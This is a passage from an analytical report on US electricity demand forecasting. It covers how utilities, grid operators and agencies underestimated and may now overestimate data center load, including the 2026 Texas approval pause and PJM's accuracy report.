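John Wilson, the lead author, remembers thinking in 2023 that 38 GW was "huge", according to Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years*. The reports also include arguments for building more transmission lines, but their totals come from the utilities' own numbers.

Much of the increase that the table shows for 2025 was already public in 2024. In *Strategic Industries Surging*, Wilson, Zimmerman and Gramlich (2024) counted about 66 GW of growth for 2024 to 2029 in that year's filings, then added 61 GW that utilities and grid operators had announced since filing, for a total of about 128 GW. Texas accounted for 36.9 GW of the updates, PJM for 15.2 GW, Georgia Power for 7.3 GW and the Pacific Northwest for 2 GW. The 2025 total includes only one such update, 16 GW from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP),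 which runs the grid in part of the central United States. Without it, the 2025 total would be 150 GW.

Part of the Texas update came from a change in what ERCOT counted. ERCOT had told FERC to expect a 2029 peak of 88.1 GW. A new state law then required it to include customers who had not signed a contract, if the local transmission owner vouched for them in an "officer letter". ERCOT counted half of that load, and Wilson and his co-authors estimated that this brought the 2029 forecast to about 125 GW. Many of the customers were new, since the utility Oncor alone had requests for 103 GW, but the old method would have left out those without contracts.

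Some announced increases in demand did not appear in utilities' filings. The Tennessee Valley Authority had said its demand growth could reach 1 GW a year, but the growth it forecast in its 2024 filing was lower than in the previous year's.

Five planning areas (ERCOT, PJM, SPP, Georgia Power and the Midwestern grid operator MISO) account for almost nine-tenths of the increase in the 2030 forecast between the 2022 and 2025 filings. Florida Power & Light lowered its forecast by 2.5 GW. Wilson and colleagues attribute roughly 90 of the 166 GW to data centers, 30 GW to factories, 10 GW to oil, gas and mining, and the rest to causes such as electric cars and heating. AI's share of the 90 GW is unknown because no public utility forecast tracks AI separately. AI made up only 10–20% of data center demand in 2024.

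### What had happened by 2025

Most of the gap between the 2022 and 2025 forecasts concerns demand in 2030, which nobody can check yet, but the 2022 forecast for 2025 can be checked. In their 2022 filings, utilities projected that the national peak would rise from 804 GW in 2022 to 822 GW in 2025. In their 2025 filings, they estimated the 2025 peak at 829 GW, so it grew by 25 GW instead of 18. They had underestimated growth by more than a quarter, but the peak itself by less than 1%. Wilson and colleagues treat 829 GW as the actual figure, but it is an estimate from the utilities rather than a meter reading.

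Annual electricity use also grew faster than the 2022 filings implied. EIA's figure of 2.1% a year for the last five years overstates the trend because it starts from the pandemic year 2020. On another measure, which includes power lost in transmission, EIA found growth of 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2019.

In 2022, utilities expected energy use to grow 3.7% in total between 2025 and 2030, or 0.7% a year. In 2025, they expected it to grow 5.7% a year over the same period. Growth has recently been about 2% a year, nearly three times the 2022 forecast and about a third of the 2025 one, so the later forecast will be right only if growth speeds up considerably.

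### Dominion and Georgia Power

Dominion's zone of the PJM power grid includes Data Center Alley in northern Virginia. PJM's forecast of the zone's data center load in July 2025, made about six months ahead, was 11% too low, although most of the buildings that would draw the power must already have been standing. Dominion reported that its large data centers had a load factor (average load divided by peak load) of 82% in 2024. If that held for the whole zone, the 5,563 MW that its data centers drew in July would amount to about 40 TWh a year, more than half of the 73 TWh that Berkeley Lab had projected data centers nationwide would use in 2020.

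PJM's forecasts of its 2030 peak, which include Dominion, rose with each filing, as did Georgia Power's.

| Year of filing | PJM, 2030 summer peak (GW) | Georgia Power, 2030 summer peak (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 153.8 | 16.2 |
| 2023 | 157.9 | 17.4 |
| 2024 | 167.9 | 23.3 |
| 2025 | 183.9 | 25.8 |

By January 2026 PJM expected a peak of 156.4 GW that summer, higher than the peak it had forecast in 2022 for 2030. In December 2023 it approved $1.2 billion of transmission projects to bring power to Data Center Alley, in Dominion's territory in northern Virginia. Wilson and colleagues found in 2024 that utilities in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana together expected about as much new large load as Dominion did. During that year PJM's utilities doubled the large load they expected by 2029, from 15 GW to 30 GW.

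Georgia Power went from expecting no growth to expecting 45% in five years. In its 2022 filing, it forecast a slightly lower peak for 2030 than for 2029. In October 2023 the company updated its integrated resource plan and raised its load forecast by 4 GW, and it sent the same forecast to FERC in 2024. By November 2024 its list of possible large loads by 2029, more than 85% of them data centers, had grown by almost another 15 GW. Wilson and his co-authors noticed that the company seemed to count about half of this list in its forecast, and they inferred a 2029 peak of 29.7 GW. In its next filing, the company forecast a much lower peak of 25.8 GW for 2030.

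Georgia Power also built a margin of safety into the forecast. According to the 2024 report, which drew on testimony by the staff of Georgia's utility commission, the forecast is designed to have a 95% chance of being too high. Under the rule for unequal costs, this is the cheapest plan only if a missing megawatt costs 19 times as much as a spare one. The company's rising forecasts therefore reflect both new customers and its fear of running short, and the published totals do not separate the two. Still, the 2022 forecast was plainly too low, because the 2025 filing implies a peak of about 17.8 GW in 2025, more than the company had expected for 2030.

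### Data center projections by EIA and the IEA

According to EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026), the agency's 2026 outlook is the first to report data center servers separately. It projects that they will use between 446 and 818 TWh in 2050, not counting their cooling.

Utility Dive reported that the top figure is more than 16 times what servers used in 2020, which puts server use that year at about 50 TWh. Adding 50% for cooling and other overheads gives roughly 75 TWh, close to Berkeley Lab's 73 TWh. The expectation of flat demand therefore seems to have held until about 2020 and failed in the years after.

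EIA's range depends heavily on its assumptions about AI hardware. According to the American Public Power Association, the number of installed AI servers in the outlook grows exponentially until at least 2040. In the baseline, servers then become more efficient than past trends suggest, and their average power draw falls 10% every three years. The high case leaves out that improvement and gives AI servers a larger share of the total. Even so, a 16-fold rise over 30 years is less than 10% growth a year.

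The IEA estimates that electricity use by the world's data centers grew 17% in 2025. *Energy demand from AI*, part of an April 2025 IEA report, projects in its base case that data centers will use about 945 TWh in 2030. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which the IEA published a year later, estimates use at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030. The agency says that growth in 2025 was in line with its projections. These projections have started better than its solar forecasts did, but the comparison covers only one year and relies on the IEA's own estimate of 2025 use.

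The new projection has yearly additions increasing, whereas the solar projections kept them level. Data centers' electricity use rose by about 70 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by an average of 93 TWh a year until 2030. The percentage growth rate still slows at once, from 17% to about 14%. The slowdown is much sharper for data centers built for AI. Their use grew 50% in 2025, but the projected tripling by 2030 requires only 25% a year. The IEA attributes the slowdown to shortages of chips, memory, grid equipment and connections, and it expects the memory shortage to last at least through 2027. If overall growth continued at 17%, data centers would use about 1,060 TWh in 2030.

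EIA's short-term forecasts cover total electricity demand, and the agency has revised them both up and down. In June 2026 it expected Americans to use 4,397 TWh in 2027, Reuters reported. By September it expected 4,349 TWh, according to the Arizona Daily Star, which also mentioned a pause in connecting new data centers in Texas. Expected growth in 2027 fell from 3.0% to 1.9%.

### Why the forecasts were too low

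Forecasters fitted their statistical models to years in which electricity use hardly grew. After the mid-1990s, electricity use appeared to stop growing in step with economic output, as *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP* shows. An econometric model fitted to that period will predict that a growing economy needs little extra power. In 2022, nearly all utilities' ten-year forecasts still included no large growth from data centers, new factories or hydrogen plants, according to Wilson and colleagues. Forecasters had concentrated on population, temperature and the economy. In *Load Forecasting for a Structurally Uncertain Grid* (2026), Ilya Chernyakhovskiy of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a federal energy laboratory, argues that precise weather modeling gives false precision when the baseline is inaccurate.

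Learning from recent growth can explain only the start of the revisions. The peak growth expected in the filings rose from 0.58% a year in 2022 to 0.93% in 2023 and 1.58% in 2024, according to slides by Grid Strategies' president published by the Dallas Fed. In 2025 it reached 3.7%. The actual peak grew about 1% a year from 2022 to 2025. A forecaster who corrected part of the error each year, as NERC's members seem to have done after 1977, would have ended up near 1%. The later rates must therefore come from what customers said they would build. Utilities changed their forecasting method during these three years, and that change explains more of the revision than slow adjustment to measured growth does.

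Forecasters also expected efficiency gains to keep offsetting the growth in computing, as they had in the 2010s. But improvements in PUE, one of the main sources of savings, had already stalled. The industry average has stayed above 1.5 since about 2020, according to the Uptime Institute survey cited in the 2024 report. Chips and software kept improving, and the IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But people began using AI for reasoning, video and work by software agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If each unit of work takes a tenth of the energy but the typical request requires a hundred times as much work, each request uses ten times as much electricity.

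Customers gave forecasters little information, and what they gave was hard to interpret. As in 2000, a large customer might be discussing one project with many utilities, according to CSIS's *Strategic Perspectives on U.S. Electric Demand Growth*. Owners also filled their data centers gradually. PacifiCorp no longer includes new data centers in its forecasts because it expects them to arrange their own supply. The IEA has asked technology companies to disclose more about their energy use.

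National statistics would not have shown the growth clearly either, because they count data centers in the commercial sector, with offices, shops and schools. Servers used about 7% of commercial electricity in 2025. If their use grows 17% in a year, commercial use rises by only 1.2%, and weather alone has changed total electricity sales by more than that in a single year. An analyst would need several years of commercial totals to be sure that the trend had changed. The change was visible by May 2025, when EIA expected commercial use to grow 2.6% a year from 2020 to 2026, compared with 0.7% for homes.

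Surveys could have revealed the change sooner, but EIA surveys commercial buildings only once every several years. Its pilot surveys of data centers began more than three years after ChatGPT was released.

Some of the growth could not have been in any 2022 forecast, however good the data. A forecaster could have recorded the load already growing in Virginia, but not the demand for a product that did not exist yet. Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, and its subsidies led to announcements of almost 900 factories and other projects in transportation and clean energy.

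### How old the information was

Projects take a long time to appear in national totals after customers tell utilities about them, as the dates in PJM's 2025 forecast illustrate.

| Date | Step | Age of the utilities' information |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Utilities tell PJM what large loads they expect | New |
| January 2025 | PJM publishes its forecast | 2–3 months |
| Early fall 2025 | The year's Form 714 data are public | About 11 months |
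| November 2025 | Grid Strategies publishes the national total | About 13 months |
| January 2026 | PJM publishes its next forecast | About 15 months |

The customers had made their plans before October 2024, so the real delay is longer. By September 2025, two months before the national total came out, PJM was considering new requests that could raise its 2030 forecast by as much as 27 GW.

A delay of 13 months matters more when demand is growing quickly. If data center load grows 17% a year, a reading that is 13 months old is 16% below the current level. If it grows 50% a year, as electricity use by AI-focused data centers did in 2025, the reading is 36% too low. A forecaster who starts from the old reading also has to estimate how much load grew during those 13 months.

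Georgia Power published its 4 GW increase in October 2023, but the increase first entered Grid Strategies' national count of filings in December 2024. *The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over* (Wilson and Zimmerman, 2023) gave a national total of 38 GW and already called it a likely underestimate. RealClearWire's *The Era of Flat Power Demand Is Over* (2023) reported that utilities in North Carolina, Tennessee and Arizona had also gone above the figures they had sent to FERC.

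Official studies then relied on outdated forecasts. In November 2024, NERC used 2023 forecasts to recommend 35 GW of additional transmission capacity between regions. A month later, Grid Strategies estimated five-year demand growth at more than three times the 2023 figure.

The filings need a lot of correction. FERC doesn't seem to check the forecasts, and some planning areas report numbers in the wrong units. Some areas also lie inside others, so adding up the filings would count the same load twice. FERC publishes no total. NERC publishes one each year, but Grid Strategies' report was the one that drew press attention for showing clearly that the forecasts had begun to climb, according to the firm's *Load Growth Forecast Reports*.

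A new data center can take one or two years to build. New power plants take an average of five years from connection request to operation, and large transmission lines take six to ten. Planners who wait for the national demand total therefore lose at least half of a fast project's construction time, and any plants or lines they then decide to build will open years after the data center does.

### Forecasts built from chips and computing

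Analysts outside the power industry estimate demand by multiplying the number of AI chips they expect manufacturers to ship by the power each one draws, then adding cooling and other overheads. This avoids counting a project several times when its developer asks several utilities to serve it, because each chip can run in only one building. It also limits the forecast to what chip factories can produce.

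In May 2024, the investment bank TD Cowen used anticipated chip shipments to project 65 GW of new data center demand by 2030. Utilities' filings that year showed about as much new demand from all customers combined. The IEA also relied on near-term server shipments for its 2025 projection, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. Its forecast for that year held up, but PJM's forecast for Dominion's data centers, which relied on customers' plans, did not. The comparison somewhat favors the IEA, because errors in different places can cancel out in a world total but not in one zone.

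Chip shipments do not determine power use by themselves. Suppose manufacturers ship AI servers rated at 1,000 MW in total. Chernyakhovskiy's ranges for data centers run from 40% to 90% for how heavily owners use the equipment, from 1.1 to 1.8 for PUE, and from 1 to 1.3 for the ratio of peak to average load. The middle values are 70%, 1.3 and 1.15:

peak load = 1,000 MW × 0.70 × 1.3 × 1.15 = 1,046 MW

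The result is 440 MW with all three assumptions at their lowest and 2,106 MW with all three at their highest. Such extremes are unlikely to coincide, but each assumption matters. Barclays, another bank, projected 10 GW of AI load by 2027 from near-term chip supply and a PUE of 1.2. At the industry average of about 1.5, the same chips would need 12.5 GW. But new AI data centers may well be more efficient than average, so 1.2 is not necessarily an error.

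These forecasts varied as widely as the utilities' successive forecasts did. In 2024 the industry's estimates of five-year growth ranged from 10 to 65 GW. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie expected 23 GW of AI data centers in five years, although a sample of utilities had announced 93 GW of data center demand. Some of the spread comes from counting different things, such as AI alone or all data centers, but 10 GW and 65 GW would require very different numbers of power plants. Shipment data also doesn't show where the chips will go, so Georgia Power could not have used a national figure to work out how much to build.

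For later years, for which nobody has yet ordered chips, analysts can extrapolate from the growth in computing. EPRI and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, published *Scaling Intelligence: The Exponential Growth of AI's Power Needs* in August 2025. Such projections are very sensitive to the growth rate. If the computing used for AI doubles every year while chips do a third more work each year with the same electricity, power use grows 50% a year and is 7.6 times as high after five years. If computing grows 70% a year instead, power use is only 3.4 times as high. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity use by 2030, which is near the lower result, but in 2025 their use grew at the rate that leads to the higher one.

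The utilities' forecasts soon exceeded those of the chip forecasters. By December 2024, the utilities' updated forecasts included more than 90 GW of data center load, and in 2025 the figure was still about 90 GW. TD Cowen's estimate of 65 GW, which had looked high compared with the filings of early 2024, was now about 25 GW below the utilities' figure. Wilson and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen outside estimates and found that all of them implied growth well below what the utilities expected.

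## Whether data center forecasts are now too high, 2025–2026

Utilities' 2025 filings project 90 GW of data center growth, while TD Cowen projects 65 GW. This gap is the main evidence that forecasters who missed the AI boom now expect too much of it. But in the summer of 2025, metered data center demand in the PJM region was about 600 MW higher than PJM had forecast. Both findings may be right, because they concern different years.

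### The 25 GW gap

Wilson and colleagues concluded that the utilities' total for data centers was about 40% too high. They also checked it against data from Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects. Cleanview listed about 60 GW due to open before 2029, though it may have missed some projects.

Utilities start from data centers' requests for power in their own territories, and only a few allow for shortages of power plants and transmission lines. They also tend to make similar assumptions about how many projects developers will finish and how quickly customers will fill them. If those assumptions are too optimistic, the errors don't cancel when the forecasts are added up.

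The filings also suggest that utilities' forecasts of energy use may be too high. The new energy use and new peak demand that utilities expect by 2030 imply a load factor of 96% for the added load. Dominion measured 82% at its large data centers, and Duke Energy plans for 80%. Electric heating explains some of the difference, since it adds energy use in winter without raising the summer peak, but Wilson and colleagues suspect that some utilities assume data centers run at close to 100%. In a year, 90 GW of data centers would use about 650 TWh at 82% and about 790 TWh at 100%.

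The weak point in the comparison is that TD Cowen published the 65 GW figure in May 2024, and other analysts have since become much more optimistic. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts 33.8 GW due to open in 2027 in its top 20 states and expects another 62.2 GW nationwide in 2028 (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). Those two years add up to 96 GW, more than the utilities expected in five years.

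Data centers can draw less from the grid than their full capacity, however. In a Wood Mackenzie project list that Wilson and colleagues cite, only 9% of planned data centers have on-site power plants, but they make up a third of the planned capacity. If a third of the 96 GW came with its own power and the rest drew 80% of its capacity from the grid, the grid would have to supply about 51 GW. Reaching 90 GW would then take another 39 GW in the rest of the five years, which is possible. SemiAnalysis sells its model to investors, and developers had not started most of the 2028 projects. Still, it is no longer fair to claim, as it was in late 2025, that every outside estimate is well below 90 GW.

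### Requests that exceed projects

Developers' requests are a much worse guide to future load than the utilities' forecasts. Georgia Power's list of possible large loads has grown to more than 68 GW, over two and a half times the peak the company forecast for 2030, but over 80% of it is at an early stage. The company had already left most of the list out of its forecast, which added only about 8 GW between 2025 and 2030. Up to 13.6 GW of the list is beyond the early stage, so the size of the list alone can't show that the forecast is too high.

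Requests in Texas are larger still. ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW of requests in June 2026 and about 474 GW by August 3, roughly 90% of it for data centers, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. The August total is more than five times the highest load the Texas grid has ever served. The publication noted that neither figure is a forecast of what developers will build.

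Outside trackers can find only a fraction of these projects. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, used Cleanview's records to count 88.4 GW of planned data centers in Texas and 20.2 GW in Georgia. The Texas total is about a fifth of the data center requests to ERCOT, and the Georgia total is less than a third of Georgia Power's list. Some of the missing projects may be real but secret, since developers have often had local officials sign nondisclosure agreements.

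Many other requests are probably duplicates or speculative. In Texas, 362 requests totaling 294 GW lacked either a qualifying engineering study or a computer model that ERCOT requires, according to Baxtel's *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*. Baxtel runs a data center directory, so it is not the best source for the exact count. It also says, plausibly, that developers file separate requests for phases of the same project, ask for more power than they need, or reserve a place in the queue for land that has no customer or financing. The 362 requests average about 810 MW each, whereas the average data center now operating in the U.S. uses 30 to 60 MW.

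Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW data center and asks five utilities in different states for a quote. Each utility, knowing that many projects fail, gives the request a 50% chance and adds 250 MW to its forecast. The national total rises by 1,250 MW for a project that can use 500 MW at most. The developer will build at only one site, so the five chances can add up to at most 100%, or 20% each on average. Cisco's customers created the same problem in 2000 by placing duplicate orders.

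James Burke, the chief executive of Vistra, which owns power plants in Texas, blamed overstated queues on "speculation from developers" (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*).

### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in ERCOT's connection process and barred projects from moving forward until it was complete (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026: *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*). ERCOT will refuse to connect any project that does not meet the requirements. The order led ERCOT to delay its review of pending requests (Walton, 2026: *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

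The pause covers less than its wording suggests. About 300 large data centers could face delays, but many other projects fall outside the order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW, nearly 20% of the US pipeline, and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to POWER's *Batch Zero*. That is about a tenth of the 474 GW in the queue, which gives a rough idea of how much of it BloombergNEF considered credible.

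The audit has also delayed the forecast that planners need. ERCOT had been preparing to study many large requests together in a process called Batch Zero. In its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), ERCOT asked state regulators for more time to check which projects qualify. It warned that the delay would hold up its long-term load forecast and the reliability assessment that depends on it, and could postpone its December report on capacity and reserves (also reported in Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). The Batch Zero results are due on April 9, 2027, but in August ERCOT did not yet know whether it could meet that date.

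In September the state's environmental agency also stopped issuing permits to data centers, which blocked developers who had hoped to avoid the grid by building their own gas plants. ERCOT plans to file its audit report on December 10, but Barkin and colleagues note that the filing alone will not restart approvals.

### The November elections

Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium until lawmakers pass new protections, won the Texas governor's race in November. The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, 2027, and Republicans still control the state senate, so ending the pause will take a deal. The permit freeze will have run for about eight months if it lasts through the session, or nearly a year if it lasts until new laws take effect in late summer.

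Democrats who had campaigned on reining in data centers won congressional and governors' races, and voters approved dozens of local measures against them, according to Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers*. The analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faces new risk, according to Wilden (2026), *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*. Cleanview counts 158.6 GW, or 41% of planned capacity, in nine states where the governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. Another 69.2 GW is in states where the election winner wants to change tax breaks or other rules.

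Both figures exceed the 90 GW that utilities expect, but they count plans, most of which the forecasts never included. Cleanview's percentages imply a national pipeline of about 387 GW. If every project in the nine states were canceled, about 228 GW would remain, two and a half times what the utilities forecast. The elections could therefore make a particular utility's forecast much too high, especially in Texas or Georgia, but the national forecast could still be met.

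Pauses also delay load more often than they eliminate it. In September 2026 Barkin and colleagues estimated that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW in places with local restrictions faced any delay, because most of the projects had legal protection or would not need the blocked approval until later. A freeze across all of Texas is more serious, because the state accounts for nearly 30% of the capacity they expect in 2028, or about 18 GW. A year's delay would move much of that into 2029, which would make forecasts for 2028 far too high but might hardly affect forecasts for 2030.

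The midterm elections may change how much power data centers in the PJM region use at peak demand. Allsup (2026), in *What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM*, reports that incoming leaders who campaigned on affordable energy will help write the rules for curtailment, which requires customers to cut their use when power is short. Data centers that must cut back on the hottest afternoons would add less to the peak, as flexible crypto mines do.

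No utility could have included the results of these elections in a forecast it filed in 2025. If load in 2028 falls short because of a moratorium, the forecast may still have correctly estimated how much electricity customers wanted, even though it failed to predict the moratorium.

### PJM's first accuracy report

The best evidence that forecasts are too low comes from PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026), which compares the large loads in PJM's January 2025 forecast with what utilities measured that July. PJM could publish figures for four zones.

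| Zone | Forecast for July 2025 (MW) | Actual (MW) | Error (forecast minus actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | −593 (−11%) |
| AEP (Ohio and nearby states) | 1,761 | 1,726 | +35 (+2%) |
| ComEd (northern Illinois) | 546 | 623 | −77 (−12%) |
| PSEG (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | +34 (+13%) |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 | −601 (−7%) |

Dominion accounts for nearly all of the error. In the other three zones combined, PJM forecast 2,596 MW and data centers drew 2,604 MW, though only because errors in both directions nearly canceled out. The report therefore shows that PJM and its utilities underestimated how fast customers were filling buildings in the country's largest data center market, not that they generally forecast too low.

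Boyd (2026) cautions in *Data Center Accuracy Report*, a PJM presentation, that the utilities that tell PJM what to expect also supply the actual readings, and that the older forecasts may include some large loads other than data centers. If part of the 7,566 MW was meant for factories, for example, PJM expected even less from data centers, and its error was larger than it looks.

The test is also small, covering one month and a total error of about 0.4% of the region's summer peak. Its result can't be extended to 2030, because PJM expects more of the load to be in zones with no published readings. Those zones account for about 5% of the forecast load in 2026 and a quarter of it in 2030. PPL's zone in Pennsylvania alone rises from under 2% to 13%. Dominion had 68% of measured data center load in July 2025, but PJM's 2026 forecast puts its share of large loads at 36% in 2030. Boyd writes that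 PJM gets frequent questions about how certain these loads are and plans to publish the comparison every May.

### What developers are building

Construction progress offers evidence about the years between PJM's test and 2030. In May 2026, developers had not started building much of the capacity planned for 2027. Because a data center takes one or two years to build, this seemed to support the case that forecasts were too high. By November, Barkin and colleagues found that roughly three quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in their top 20 states was under construction. The two counts may not cover the same projects, but if they do, many developers were starting late rather than bluffing.

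In early November, Thomas put the capacity under construction nationwide at 56.7 GW. This is the strongest evidence against treating 65 GW as a ceiling, because developers were already building almost that much four years before the end of 2030. But some of those buildings will generate their own power, and some will fill slowly, as the Silicon Valley data center did in 2001.

Data center operators have also kept raising their capital spending, which is stronger evidence of future power demand than requests for grid connections, since those cost little and developers can abandon them. A company that has paid for chips loses money every month they sit unused, so it has a strong reason to find power for them somewhere. The spending is much weaker evidence of where that will be, or whether the power will come from the grid.

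### Low for next year, high for 2030

Next year's load depends mostly on how fast customers fill buildings that already have power, but load five years out depends on how many requests for power turn into buildings. A utility's forecast can therefore be too low for next year and too high for five years out.

Suppose a utility's data centers draw 1,000 MW today and would draw 1,500 MW if full. The utility expects customers to fill the space evenly over five years, so it forecasts 1,100 MW for next year. Customers move in faster and the load reaches 1,250 MW, so the forecast was 12% too low. The utility also has requests for another 4,000 MW within five years. It counts three quarters of that and assumes the existing data centers will be full, so its five-year forecast is 4,500 MW. Developers finish only half of the requested 4,000 MW and the load reaches 3,500 MW, so that forecast was 29%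 too high. A reviewer who checked only the first year would have told the utility to raise its forecasts, even though the five-year forecast was already too high.

Shortages of equipment and power plants strengthen the pattern, because they hardly affect buildings already connected to the grid. Wilden (2026), in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*, reported an estimate by the consulting firm Ascend Analytics that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connection in Texas will not have matching generation by 2030. If so, much of that load can't appear on time even if every customer intends to build. A forecast could then be right about how much power customers want but far too high as a forecast of how much they will use, and utilities rarely make clear which they are forecasting.

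Official forecasters have started to lower their forecasts for 2027 and 2028. PJM's January 2026 forecast cut the 2028 peak by 2.6%, and EIA lowered its estimate of 2027 electricity use over the summer. The utilities' 90 GW is probably still too high as a forecast of load on the grid in 2030. The 25 GW gap is a poor measure of the excess, because the lower number comes from 2024 and construction has nearly caught up with it.

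### What each speaker stands to gain

Investor-owned utilities gain from high forecasts, which lead to a larger rate base. According to *IPPs see power supply hedging, load management as keys to affordability* (Howland, 2026), the chief executive of Constellation, a large owner of power plants, complained that independent generators could offer utilities electricity at "a small fraction of new-build costs" but found little interest because utilities earn no return on a good contract. This is the Averch–Johnson argument, made by a company that wants to sell those contracts.

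Utilities also talk to investors, who reward expected growth. Lutz (2026) reports in *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* that after the elections, utility executives who had been promoting their data center pipelines began to stress other sources of growth and their concern about bills. The projects had not changed much in a few weeks, so what executives say about a pipeline is a poor measure of its size.

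Owners of existing power plants benefit when investors expect strong demand, but also when competitors and utilities build fewer new plants. *Vistra supports Texas data center pause, execs say* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that Vistra supported the pause and that Burke wanted "to see the queues culled". A shorter queue would help planners as well as generators that already have power to sell to the remaining customers.

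Developers gain from large requests, which hold a place in the queue and can help them raise money, as long as the requests cost little to make. Consumer advocates gain from low forecasts, which help them argue against new spending and higher bills, and the public is unlikely to blame them for a blackout. Cleanview and SemiAnalysis both sell data about data centers, and market turmoil helps their sales whether the market rises or falls.

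Statements against a speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Grid Strategies argues for building more transmission lines, so a higher forecast would have helped its case, but its staff concluded that the utilities' data center figure was too high. The other example is PJM's report, in which the operator disclosed its own error.

### Who pays for each error

A forecast that is too high can raise customers' bills before anyone builds a plant, because the price in PJM's capacity auctions depends on how close forecast load comes to available supply. In most of the region the price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024, and $269.92 a year later. For the year beginning in June 2027 it reached a cap of about $333. Plant retirements and changes in how PJM counts capacity also pushed prices up, so data centers did not cause all of the increase.

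A household responsible for 3 kW of the peak accounts for about $32 a year in costs at the first of those prices and about $365 at the last, before any reserve margin. Retail rates pass on these costs in different ways, often after a delay.

The 4,414 MW that PJM removed from its 2028 forecast would cost about $540 million a year at $333 per megawatt per day. A lower forecast can save customers more by reducing the price. If PJM buys 140,000 MW, a $50 drop in that price saves them about $2.6 billion a year. A data center that never opens can therefore raise bills for people hundreds of miles away, and they don't get the money back when the developer cancels.

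Where utilities own the plants, customers pay for a high forecast later and for longer. If utilities spent $2 million per megawatt on plants for the 25 GW that Wilson and colleagues doubt, the total would be $50 billion. With a 10% return and a 40-year life, customers would owe about $6.25 billion in the first year, not counting fuel. Spread over all US electricity sales, this is only about $15 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kWh. But the growth is concentrated in a few areas, so customers in Georgia or Virginia could pay many times that. Georgia's utility commission influences how much of the risk stays with other customers, because it sets the terms on which Georgia Power serves data centers. Where merchant generators own the plants, they would bear the losses themselves, as they did after 2001.

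When a forecast is too low, the operator buys too little capacity and has to rely on its reserves. PJM's reserves can easily cover an error of 601 MW. An error of several thousand MW would raise prices for everyone, and in a heat wave some customers would lose power. Under the curtailment rules that PJM's states are about to negotiate, those customers could be the data centers. Without such rules, households would share the cuts.

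## New methods for forecasting data centers and other large loads, 2025–2026

By 2025 almost no utility used its whole list of connection requests as its forecast. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer 2025), a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid planners and engineers, reviewed what utilities did instead. Wilson (2026), in *Increasing the Certainty and Transparency of Load Forecasts*, described five of the review's nine findings as favorable. But most of the new methods were only a few years old, and utilities were still revising nearly all of them. Utilities also described large loads so inconsistently that outsiders could hardly compare one forecast with another.

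### Counting only committed projects

PJM counts a project due to open within three years only if it has a firm commitment, such as a contract for electric service, according to RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty*. For later projects, PJM looks for milestones such as control of the site or money already committed. It derates projects that lack them, counting only part of the requested load. PJM first used these rules in its January 2026 forecast, which lowered the expected peak for 2028.

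The looser rule for later years makes sense, since a project due in 2028 should have a contract by 2026 but one due in 2032 usually would not. AEP Ohio counts only customers with signed agreements, according to *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the consulting firm E3. That works for the next few years but leaves out nearly all later growth, however strong demand is.

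In April 2026 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, added up the loads that utilities had reported, as state law required, and got a peak of 367,790 MW for 2032, more than four times its figure for 2026. ERCOT stressed that the total "is not a prediction of what will be built". Its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state's utility commission two ways to reduce the total. One was to measure what share of the large computing loads due by March 2026 had connected, and to apply that rate to the rest. The other was to screen the loads using Batch Zero, a joint study of large connection requests.

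In Batch Zero, ERCOT sorts more than 450 GW of requests into Base Load (mature projects with finished studies), Studied Load (projects ERCOT still has to study) and Excluded Load (projects that must wait for a later batch). ERCOT (2026) expected roughly 100 GW to qualify as Base or Studied Load. On June 18 the commission told ERCOT to base the forecast on the Base Load projects. Commissioners argued that this would ground planning in actual numbers, but they had rejected the only option based on what earlier projects had done.

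By late July ERCOT expected demand to double in six years (Cobler, 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*). That would be about 170 GW, less than half the April total. The Batch Zero results were not due until August, and the governor's audit then delayed the work that depends on them. In the data it sent to NERC, ERCOT used the previous year's large-load forecast as a placeholder.

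### Discounting requests by past results

*Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) reports ERCOT's back-test of large loads due to open between 2022 and 2024. On average they opened about 220 days late, and the data centers drew 49.8% of the load they had requested. ERCOT also checked projects due in 2024 that had an officer letter instead of a signed contract. By February 2025, 55.4% of their load was in service.

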